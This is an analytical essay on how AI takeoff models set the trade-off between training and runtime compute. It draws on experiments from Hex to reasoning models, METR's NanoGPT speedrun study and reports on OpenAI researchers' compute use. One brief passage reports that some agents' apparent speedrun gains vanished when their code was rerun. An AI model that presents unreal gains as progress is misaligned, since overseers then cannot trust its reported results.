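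In the log-linear formula, such a change raises a by 18%. If b stays the same, a slope of 2 in physical FLOP becomes 2.4. With a runtime cap of 4 OOMs, runtime compute can then replace at most 1.7 OOMs of training compute instead of 2. A better method of reasoning at runtime would raise b and lower the slope. Neither the FTM nor GATE lets the slope change during a simulation, although both cover a period in which AI would be redesigning the algorithms.

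## Controlled experiments behind the parameter values

Davidson's and Epoch AI's estimates of the exchange rate between training and runtime compute come from a handful of experiments published between 2021 and 2023. Most of the researchers wanted to build a better game player or problem solver, and other people worked out the exchange rate from their results. The AI systems involved are tiny or obsolete by 2026 standards, so the experiments matter mainly because takeoff models still use values derived from them.

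Comparing them requires converting model size into compute. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore takes ten times the training compute if the amount of data stays the same, and a hundred times if the data grows in proportion.

### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured the tradeoff between training and runtime compute in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself, with a tree search that examines possible continuations before each move.

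Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots. The largest runs on the 9×9 board used about 10^17 FLOP. Every network used a search of 64 nodes during training. Jones then varied the search from 1 node to 512, a range of 2.7 OOMs, and looked for the combinations of training and runtime compute that reached a given playing strength with the least compute. On logarithmic axes, these combinations lay roughly on straight lines. Increasing training compute 10 times allowed runtime compute to fall by a factor of about 15, so the exchange slope was log10(15), or about 1.2. One OOM of runtime compute therefore replaced about 0.85 OOMs of training compute, which is within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 1.

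The cap is harder to estimate. At a slope of 1.2, the full 2.7 OOMs of search would replace 2.3 OOMs of training compute. But each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, so the gains eventually shrank. The game itself also limits the gains, because a player that already plays perfectly can't improve with more compute of either kind.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less runtime compute than training compute. He settled on the explanation that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. If that's right, runtime compute should become a better substitute for training compute as the range of situations widens. The paper was well suited to testing this, since its main finding is about problem size, with each extra row and column multiplying the compute needed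 for perfect play by seven. But Jones reports the trade-off between training and runtime compute only for the 9×9 board, as a side result, and gives no margin of error for the factor of 15.

Hex also suits search unusually well. Its rules determine exactly what position each move leads to and who has won at the end, so a program can compute both. A search through possible business strategies would have to rely on estimates of both.

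### School mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested versions of GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level problems they had written. They also trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier of the same size chose one, the results were slightly better than single answers from a model with 175 billion parameters. This comparison is the source of the "30 times larger" figure in Davidson's summary.

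A model 30 times larger doesn't necessarily take 30 times the training compute. By the rule of thumb that ten times the size goes with 100 times the training compute, it would take 900 times as much, or 3 OOMs. That would put the result at the top of Davidson's range of 1 to 3. But all the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the calculation is:

- small model: 6 × 6 billion × 300 billion = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP
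- large model: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The ratio is 29, or 1.5 OOMs. Even this is slightly too high, because a better-balanced training run could have matched the large model with less compute. The large model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and developers later found that about 20 was best.

At runtime, one answer from the large model takes about 350 billion FLOP per token. A hundred answers from the small model take 1,200 billion, and the verifier takes another 1,200 billion to process them. The total is about seven times the large model's compute, a difference of 0.84 OOMs. The exchange slope is therefore 0.84 ÷ 1.46, or roughly 0.6. Counting solutions instead of FLOP would give 2 ÷ 1.46, or 1.4.

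This exchange took remarkably little compute, but the gains stopped early. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The limit of 400 is 2.6 OOMs of attempts, well short of the 4 OOMs that GATE allows before its adjustment for overtraining. A better verifier might have raised this limit without any change to the model that wrote the solutions. The verifier helped only after it was trained on many problems with known answers.

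### Programming contests

DeepMind's AlphaCode used many more attempts per problem. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters. The models spanned about 2 OOMs in size and somewhat more in training compute, because the smallest were also trained on less data. For each contest problem, a model generated up to a million programs. The system discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behavior, and submitted ten.

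The share of problems AlphaCode solved rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs it generated. Villalobos and Atkinson later calculated that AlphaCode could match its performance with 1 OOM less training compute if it used 1.5 OOMs more runtime compute, a slope of 1.5.

Two things affect how widely that number applies. First, the limit of ten submissions makes the checking imperfect, since a program can pass the example tests and still fail the hidden ones. Most jobs are closer to this than to unlimited checking, although few come with any example tests. Second, the larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in the number of programs. If the value of runtime compute depends on how well the model is trained, one slope can't describe all the models.

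### Six entries in a table

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) collected such results. Villalobos and Atkinson compared five techniques and split one of them, repeated attempts, by how hard it is to check an answer. Epoch AI reproduces their estimates of the largest trade between training and runtime compute that each technique allows. Dividing the runtime column by the training column gives an average slope.

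| Technique | Training compute (OOMs) | Runtime compute (OOMs) | Average slope | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Range falls to zero near perfect performance |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Range grows slightly |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | 2 | Range grows |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checks | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | None |
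| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown |

Overtraining and pruning save runtime compute, so a developer who wants to save training compute has to do less of them. The other techniques add runtime compute. The survey gives no numbers for chain of thought, which commercial reasoning models later extended, because in 2023 a model usually either reasoned step by step or didn't, with no setting in between.

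Villalobos and Atkinson ended these ranges where the exchange stopped being efficient, which they defined as a marginal rate of 6 to 1. Beyond that point, more runtime compute may still help, but at a worse rate. *GATE* treats that point as a hard limit. Because of this cutoff, the marginal rate can vary widely around the average slope. An exchange that averages 1.45 could start well below that and end near 6.

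Overtraining shows how much the tradeoff between training and runtime compute can vary. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a model with 7 billion parameters replaces one with 13 billion and processes 2 trillion tokens at runtime. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP at runtime. The net saving is only 1.7 × 10^22, so training must have taken an extra 0.7 × 10^22. Since the net saving is 17% of the original total for training and runtime, the original training run took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the extra is about 15% of that. Runtime compute therefore fell by 0.27 OOMs for 0.06 OOMs of additional training compute, a slope of more than 4, compared with an average of 0.6 over the whole range. Moving slightly away from the optimal ratio takes little extra training compute, but moving further takes far more for the same proportional saving at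 runtime.

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that, for a typical task, each technique saves about 1 OOM of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. In at least some cases, they found that combining two techniques saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but they considered this a special case. Overtraining and pruning, for example, combine less well because both reduce the number of parameters, so the second has less to remove. Overtraining and tree search work differently enough to combine well. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save up to 2 or 3 OOMs, with little benefit from a third technique.

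They also thought that tree search and chain of thought mainly help with tasks that break down into steps. Someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't deduce it by thinking longer, and the same goes for a model.

The numbers are larger when a program can test each answer and a wrong answer does no harm, because a model can then make a million attempts and keep the one that works. This is how the table gets to 6 OOMs of runtime compute and 3 of training. Villalobos and Atkinson named formal mathematical proofs, hacking and chip design as candidates, and expected few economically important tasks to qualify. They estimated that this range grows by about 0.75 OOMs for each OOM of training compute. They also recommended scepticism about extrapolating so far, in a note that seems to apply to the 6 OOMs.

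### How the survey became a slope of 2 and a cap of 10^5

*GATE* uses this survey to set a slope of 2 and a cap of 5 OOMs. The cap adds 4 OOMs, the midpoint of the survey's range of 2 to 6, to 1 OOM for undoing overtraining. Dividing the cap by the slope gives a training saving of 2.5 OOMs.

The choice of 2 for the slope has the least support. In the table, only repeated attempts with easy checks average a slope that high. Repeated attempts with hard checks average 1.45, and tree search averages 1. Epoch AI used 2 here but rounded the same rule of thumb down to 1 in its article on dividing compute between training and inference. The upper end of GATE's range, 4, is easier to defend. No technique averages that much, but the survey's cutoff allows marginal rates up to 6, and the marginal rate applies to a planner who pushes runtime compute to the limit.

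The midpoint of 4 OOMs averages over tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are hard to check, so it is too low for the easy-to-check tasks and too high for the others. The overestimate matters more in a model of full automation, because AI has to do the hard-to-check tasks too.

The survey supports adding an OOM for overtraining, which can be combined with other techniques, but GATE's exchange rate for that OOM looks even further off against the survey's worked example than against the table. In the example, overtraining takes 2 OOMs of extra training compute to save 1 OOM of runtime compute. Reversing it should therefore save 2 OOMs of training compute for 1 OOM of extra runtime compute, four times the half OOM that GATE allows.

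GATE's training saving of 2.5 OOMs is reasonable, since it falls in the middle of the 2 to 3 OOMs that Villalobos and Atkinson expected from combined techniques. GATE's cap is too high and its slope too steep, and these errors nearly cancel in the training saving but not in the runtime requirement. At slopes between 1 and 1.45, saving 2.5 OOMs of training compute takes between 2.5 and 3.6 OOMs of extra runtime compute, or 300 to 4,000 times the normal amount, whereas GATE requires 100,000 times. On the survey's numbers, GATE is about right on how small the training run can be but overestimates the runtime compute needed for the hardest tasks by a factor of at least 20. This holds only if those tasks break down into steps, as the combined techniques require.

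### Ten thousand attempts by small models

More recent studies vary both training compute and the number of attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Including snapshots from partway through training extended the range to about 5 orders of magnitude of training compute, up to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The models made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 harder competition problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is equivalent to having a perfect checker pick out the correct answer.

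For each number of attempts, they fitted the curve

−log(share of problems solved) = E₀ + C₀ × (training compute)^(−α)

On GSM8K with one attempt, E₀ was about 2. Taken literally, this means that no amount of training would get such a model to solve more than e^−2, or about 14%, of the problems. With 100 attempts, E₀ fell to nearly zero and the limit disappeared. Later models solve nearly all of these problems at the first attempt, so the limit can't be a general law, and a curve fitted to one family of models can be misleading outside its range.

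The power α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so extra training helped more when the model had many attempts. The reverse is also true. Schaeffer and colleagues don't calculate an exchange slope, but their fitted values allow a rough one. Going from one attempt to 10,000 raised C₀ by about 4 OOMs and α by 0.254. The training-dependent part of the formula therefore changed by 4 − 0.254 × log10(training compute) OOMs:

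| Training compute (FLOP) | Change from 10,000 attempts (OOMs) | Change per OOM of attempts | Change per OOM of training | Slope in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | −1.1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | 0.9 |
| 10^22 | −1.6 | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0.6 |

The change per OOM of training is the average of α over the range. These slopes depend on a rounded figure for C₀ and ignore the fall in E₀, which makes extra attempts even more valuable. A smaller model also uses less compute per attempt, which by the usual rule of thumb lowers the slope in FLOP by another 0.5. That would leave a slope of only 0.4 at 10^20 and 0.1 at 10^22. On short problems with a perfect check, replacing training compute took much less runtime compute than GATE assumes, and the amount needed fell as the models improved.

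The fitted values in these results were still changing at 10,000 attempts, so the limit for a perfectly checked maths problem is probably above 4 OOMs. With Cobbe's verifier, extra attempts stopped helping at 400 on the same set of problems. Most of that difference is presumably due to how answers were checked, although the models also differed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted the formula to smaller training runs and tried to forecast the largest one. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a run within about 2 OOMs of the target, or 1.5 OOMs for 10,000 attempts. GATE starts from a run of 5 × 10^25 eFLOP and applies one slope up to 10^34, more than 8 OOMs away. A different predictor, the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution, gave stable curves from runs 5 OOMs smaller. This predictor requires an existing solution, which is easy to get for school mathematics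 but impossible for an unsolved research problem.

### Choosing the model and the attempts together

Roberts and colleagues, whose finding about overtraining affects GATE's cap, worked at a smaller scale but with more freedom. Their 106 models had 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their training runs covered about three orders of magnitude of compute, up to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on eight simple tasks, such as supplying the last word of a passage or answering elementary science questions.

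One comparison gives every model the same training compute, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and the same runtime compute, 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token. That runtime compute allows two attempts from a model with 455 million parameters and 27 from one with 37 million. The smaller model also trains on far more data, about 115 billion tokens. On the last-word task, the smaller model found the answer 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the larger one, which was the best of those trained at the conventional ratio of data to size. Small overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap on some tasks. On a set of science questions, the small model scored 66.8% after fine-tuning and the conventional one scored 57.6%.

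This comparison can't yield an exchange slope because both budgets are equal, and a slope requires two systems with equal performance and different budgets. It does show a bias in the older experiments, in which Cobbe's team and DeepMind had models of standard design make many attempts. A developer who planned on many attempts from the start would train a smaller model for longer and get more out of the same runtime compute. Slopes from standard models are therefore probably too steep for a world in which developers make this trade deliberately.

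The formula that Roberts and colleagues fitted also says something about the shape of the exchange:

−log(chance of success) = E + A ÷ (parameters)^α + B ÷ (data)^β + G ÷ (attempts)^γ

The last term shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but it can't fall below zero. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a training shortfall of at most G, and each one helps less than the one before. As an example with invented numbers, let E be zero, let the training terms sum to 1 for a full-sized run and grow by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold cut in training compute, and let G be 1 and γ be 0.3.

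- With a tenth of the training compute, the model needs 6 attempts to match one attempt by the full-sized model.
- With a hundredth, it needs about 46,000.
- With a thousandth, no number of attempts is enough.

Offsetting the first OOM cut from training compute takes less than 1 OOM more attempts, while offsetting the second takes nearly 4. If the real curve has this shape, a constant slope with a sharp cap describes it poorly, and the most useful thing to know is how much training compute can be cut before the number of attempts needed rises steeply.

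The two studies differ on whether the benefit of extra attempts depends on how well the model is trained. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it does, but in the formula from Roberts and colleagues it doesn't. Roberts and colleagues also tried a second formula, which represents the spread of difficulty among questions and lets training and attempts interact. Its error in predicting the results of new overtrained models was 8.4%, compared with 2.8% for the simpler formula. That favours the simpler formula for small models on easy tasks, but 3 OOMs of training compute is a narrow range for choosing between the two.

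### From word problems to the whole economy

These experiments show that runtime compute can substitute for training compute, both in game-playing programs that search and in language models that make repeated attempts. The training savings of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude match Davidson's assumption. For short tasks whose results can be checked reliably, a slope of 2 looks too steep, if anything.

Most paid work doesn't come with a dependable check, and in many jobs a person has to do the checking. If an AI drafts a report that would take an analyst an hour to write, and a manager needs five minutes to judge each draft, judging 100 drafts takes the manager more than eight hours. The useful number of attempts is therefore closer to 5 than to 100, even though the compute for the drafts may cost almost nothing. An AI reviewer could replace the manager, at the risk of repeating what happened to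 Cobbe's verifier at 400 solutions. Other tasks, such as making an opening offer in a negotiation, allow only one attempt.

The choice of test problems also makes trading training compute for runtime compute look more favourable. Roberts and colleagues picked tasks simple enough for small models, because a model that never succeeds produces no data. If a model's success rate is one in a billion, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly show nothing, and the researcher can't tell whether the exchange is impossible or just needs a very large amount of runtime compute. Hard tasks of this kind determine the date of full automation in a takeoff model, and the experiments exclude them by design. Jones likewise stopped at the 9×9 board because it was the largest with a perfect player available for comparison.

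The parameter values are also uncertain because the range of useful runtime compute could widen or narrow as training compute grows. The largest training run in any of these language experiments, GPT-3's, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 10 OOMs less than the amount at which every task becomes feasible in GATE. If the growth that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for tasks that are easy to check continued over 10 OOMs, the range would widen by another 7.5 OOMs. For tree search, however, they found that the range vanishes as performance approaches perfection.

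To stay close to the evidence, a modeller would use separate values for different kinds of task. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, the survey supports a slope of 2 and a cap of 6 OOMs, for a training saving of 3 OOMs. For tasks whose answers are hard to check and that don't break down into steps, it supports a slope of 1.45 and a cap of 1.45 OOMs, for a saving of 1 OOM. If even a few of the hardest tasks are of the second kind, the training run needed to make every task feasible in GATE rises from 10^34 to 10^35.5 eFLOP.

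## Reasoning models and deployed agents as evidence

The experiments behind the FTM's and GATE's values predate reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

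Curves of performance against runtime compute are now fairly common, but developers seldom disclose how much training compute they used. Without that figure, a curve can provide some evidence about the runtime cap but none about the exchange slope.

### How training sets the cap

Developers train a reasoning model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring ones more likely. On hard problems, the model learns habits that use many tokens, such as checking its work or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

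A model needs some training before it can make much use of extra runtime compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model does only slightly better. But it can make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement comes from the extra tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning made up roughly 1% of the cost of training the first reasoning models.

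In GATE's terms, 1% more training compute raised the runtime cap by about 1.5 OOMs. At GATE's default slope of 2, that is equivalent to a training run 5.5 times larger. Training and runtime compute are partly complements here, because each makes the other more valuable, whereas the FTM and GATE treat them only as substitutes. A more realistic cap than GATE's single number would rise with the amount of RL and differ between kinds of work, because developers can only use RL on tasks they can score.

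Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training alone no longer determines how capable a model is. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137, so RL and longer reasoning improved o1 more than better pre-training improved GPT-4.5.

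The comparison reports losses and scores but not GPT-4.5's pre-training compute or o1's runtime compute, so it can't give the slope of the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. If we assume that GPT-4.5's lower loss took ten times the pre-training compute, ten points on the index would be worth one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, and o1's lead over GPT-4o would be worth about 1.5 OOMs, which is within Davidson's range of 1 to 3.

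### Ord's comparison of RL and runtime compute

Ord's main result comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and the other against runtime compute, each over a hundredfold range. Over that range, more runtime compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

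Ord checks this against later models. Scores on another version of the test rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude, first with o1 and then with o3. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matches o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker support because Ord infers GPT-5's extra RL from the pattern he is testing.

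One OOM of RL compute is thus worth about half an OOM of runtime compute, so the exchange slope would be 0.5 if "training compute" meant only RL. Takeoff models use total training compute, so their slope depends on how large RL is compared with pre-training. Each row of the table keeps pre-training fixed and multiplies RL compute by ten, which saves half an OOM of runtime compute.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Rise in total training compute (OOMs) | Exchange slope |
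|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.04 | 13 |
| 10% to 100% | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 0.96 | 0.5 |

A developer at the end of the first row who went back to 1% would save 8% of training compute but have to triple the tokens on every task, which is a very poor trade. At the end of the third row, the same tripling would save 82%. Early reasoning models were near the top of the table. A chart from xAI suggested that RL compute for its Grok 4 model had caught up with pre-training compute by July 2025, and in November 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind.

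A developer can also enlarge both stages together. Drawing on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord equates 100 times the pre-training with about 1,000 times the runtime compute, a slope of 1.5. Under Ord's two rules together, ten times as much of both stages would be worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 OOMs of runtime compute, which is exactly GATE's default slope. This supports the default better than Epoch AI's own derivation does, but it's shaky. Most of the 2 comes from experiments that predate reasoning models, and adding the two numbers assumes that the stages work independently of each other and of runtime compute, which isn't true of the two Claude models.

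Ord concludes that RL has few cheap gains left. Matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute, would take a million times as much RL compute. Large increases in RL compute were affordable when it was a tiny share of the training budget, but from the level used for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. He expects most further gains from RL-trained reasoning to require more tokens per task, which developers pay for each time the model is used.

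Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that when a model can already solve a task, letting it reason for longer is often more efficient than giving it more RL. But it also points out that RL makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of runtime compute. For those tasks, training raised the cap on what runtime compute could achieve.

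The reply objects that Ord estimates slopes from only a handful of data points, and that outsiders don't know the details of the training runs. Its second objection is that better methods can change the slope considerably. In one set of small experiments, a newer method called Scaled RL improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, an established one. If OpenAI's methods have improved that much since o3, an OOM of RL is now worth about 1 OOM of runtime compute, and the slope for both stages together rises to 2.5.

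The second objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the dollar cost fell about threefold in eight months. If costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the cost of a task that needs GATE's full multiplier of 100,000 would fall to its normal level in five to seven years. Adding the full decline to GATE would count cheaper hardware and better algorithms twice, because GATE already includes them.

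The thin data are the bigger problem for anyone setting a parameter. Ord's ratio describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025, mostly on one kind of mathematics problem. It would be surprising if the ratio held for GPT-6, let alone across the many orders of magnitude in a takeoff model.

### Where the curves flatten

Ord finds it fairly typical for a model's benchmark score to rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the runtime compute. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improves at this rate on the AIME, as do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or rise more slowly. None of these curves comes close to spanning 5 orders of magnitude of runtime compute, so they don't show whether improvement continues that far, which is the question for GATE.

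| System and test | Range of runtime compute | Where gains flatten | Exchange slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | 2 OOMs | Still rising at about 80% | 0.5 for RL alone; total training compute undisclosed |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, AIME | About 1.5 OOMs beyond the base model | Still rising | None; training compute undisclosed |
| Two models compared by MIRI, GPQA-diamond | 1.2 OOMs | Past a threshold that depends on training compute | 1.2, in tokens |
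| AI agents, NanoGPT speedrun | Up to more than $10,000 | People do better beyond $0 to $3,000 | None; training compute undisclosed |

Part of the trouble is that a model eventually has few benchmark questions left to get right. If accuracy follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, and a 100-fold increase in runtime compute raises it from 20% to 80%, a second 100-fold increase raises it only to 98.5%. The curve flattens there whether or not the model could use more runtime compute to solve harder problems.

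On harder tests, by contrast, a model may still be improving when the evaluation ends. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argues that the point where a current model stops improving can be weeks or months of thinking away, according to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. A month of continuous thinking is 2.9 OOMs more than an hour, and few evaluators will wait a month for a score. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) warns that comparing models at one fixed budget becomes less useful when scores are still rising at high spending, and recommends the curves that AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has published for several benchmarks. A cap of 4 or 5 OOMs is therefore hard to confirm or rule out for tasks that allow this much thinking time.

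Results from the NanoGPT speedrun are less encouraging. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and by March 2026 the record was under 90 seconds. METR (2026) gave agents continuous access to 32 high-end chips, let total spending pass $10,000, and compared the results with the cost of human work. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

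METR calls the budget at which people overtake an agent the agent's "expenditure horizon". The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, and $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR ran their code again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements but then found few more. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a more economical setup would have reduced the cost, but METR doubts that it would have raised the largest speed-up.

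METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run searches branches that the first has already stripped. Running the agent twice therefore may not double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000. People can reach other branches, so they keep making progress after the agent has stopped.

This counts against the FTM, in which enough compute can replace any number of workers. On NanoGPT, an agent costs less than a person for the first per cent of improvement, but then can't match the person at any price METR tried. The task also had an automatic check, which should have favoured runtime compute. The failures of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are consistent with the idea that training determines the cap. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the horizons themselves are probably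 out of date.

### Longer tasks and harder thinking

Agents now use far more tokens per request than chatbots did, but the increase is a trade of runtime compute against training compute only if agents use more compute for the same amount of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates that case from one where an agent uses more compute because the job is bigger, as a person would use more hours.

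Suppose an agent uses a million tokens on a job that would take a person an hour. If it uses 8 million on an eight-hour job, its runtime requirement per worker hasn't changed. If it uses 80 million, the requirement has risen tenfold. Redwood Research expects compute to grow roughly in proportion to task length, and suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI doing longer tasks at about the same cost relative to people. One likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers probably used much more compute relative to human cost.

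Users' requests have grown larger. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had asked it for something that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% for something that would take more than an hour. The share who asked for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, from a low base. A modeller who used the rise in tokens per request to measure useful runtime compute would therefore overestimate the runtime cap, perhaps by an order of magnitude or more.

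### How much runtime compute do researchers use?

According to the argument from abundance, runtime compute will be plentiful long before AGI. Researchers at AI companies should be the first to benefit, and OpenAI has published two reports on how much its researchers use.

The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, by the investor Tom Tunguz's reading of the company's data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median was more than $600 a day, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October median at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The highest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run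 checks but stumble on core software* (2026). All these amounts are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower.

Part of the increase comes from more agents at work. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and in October they averaged 5.7 per researcher. Median spending quadrupled over the same period, so each agent-day seems to have become about twice as expensive. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. The higher cost could reflect pricier models as easily as longer reasoning.

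The October figure of $2,400 for the median researcher's AI use is twice the cost of eight hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for NanoGPT contributors. At GATE's 2025 hardware price, with hardware losing 30% of its value a year, $2,400 pays for about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is nearly 10^17 FLOP per second for a day, which is Davidson's runtime requirement for one AGI. The true amount of compute is probably smaller, since the list price also has to cover electricity, idle chips and profit. Either amount is tiny next to the surplus in the FTM, which implies enough hardware after a training run of 10^36 eFLOP to run more than a hundred AGIs per person alive.

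These numbers are consistent, because Davidson's surplus follows from a training run about 10 OOMs larger than today's. But they show that there is currently little room to trade training compute for runtime compute. If every agent used 100 times as much compute per task, the median researcher's bill would be $240,000 a day. OpenAI might pay that to get an important proof or find a security flaw, but probably wouldn't for routine coding.

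Hardware isn't idle either. OpenAI describes compute as one of the limits on its research. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips assigned to RL on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. In Davidson's argument, spare runtime compute accumulates while nobody has a better use for it, but at OpenAI longer thinking has to compete with experiments and training.

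The agents' results also depend on people. OpenAI estimates that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A researcher can supervise only so many agents at once, so supervision may become a bottleneck before runtime compute does.

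### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes RL. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and uses 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for the first Fable 5.

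These figures are in physical FLOP, whereas the thresholds in takeoff models are in effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 falls short of that by an amount that depends on how much algorithms have improved since 2020.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 eFLOP | Shortfall from 10^32 (OOMs) |
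|---|---|---|
| 0.4 OOMs a year, as in Davidson's slides | 10^28.4 | 3.6 |
| Threefold a year | 10^28.9 | 3.1 |
| Threefold a year to 2024, then tenfold | 10^29.9 | 2.1 |

Without the exchange, all three rows imply that these models can do well under 20% of cognitive tasks. That may be true across the whole economy, but it seems too low for AI research. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a lower standard than Davidson's. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. Even so, AI seems to be reaching the first milestone in research with 2 to 4 OOMs less training compute than Davidson's best guess for cognitive work in general. The exchange could account for 1 to 3 of those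 OOMs. Lower thresholds for research could account for the rest of the gap, or for all of it.

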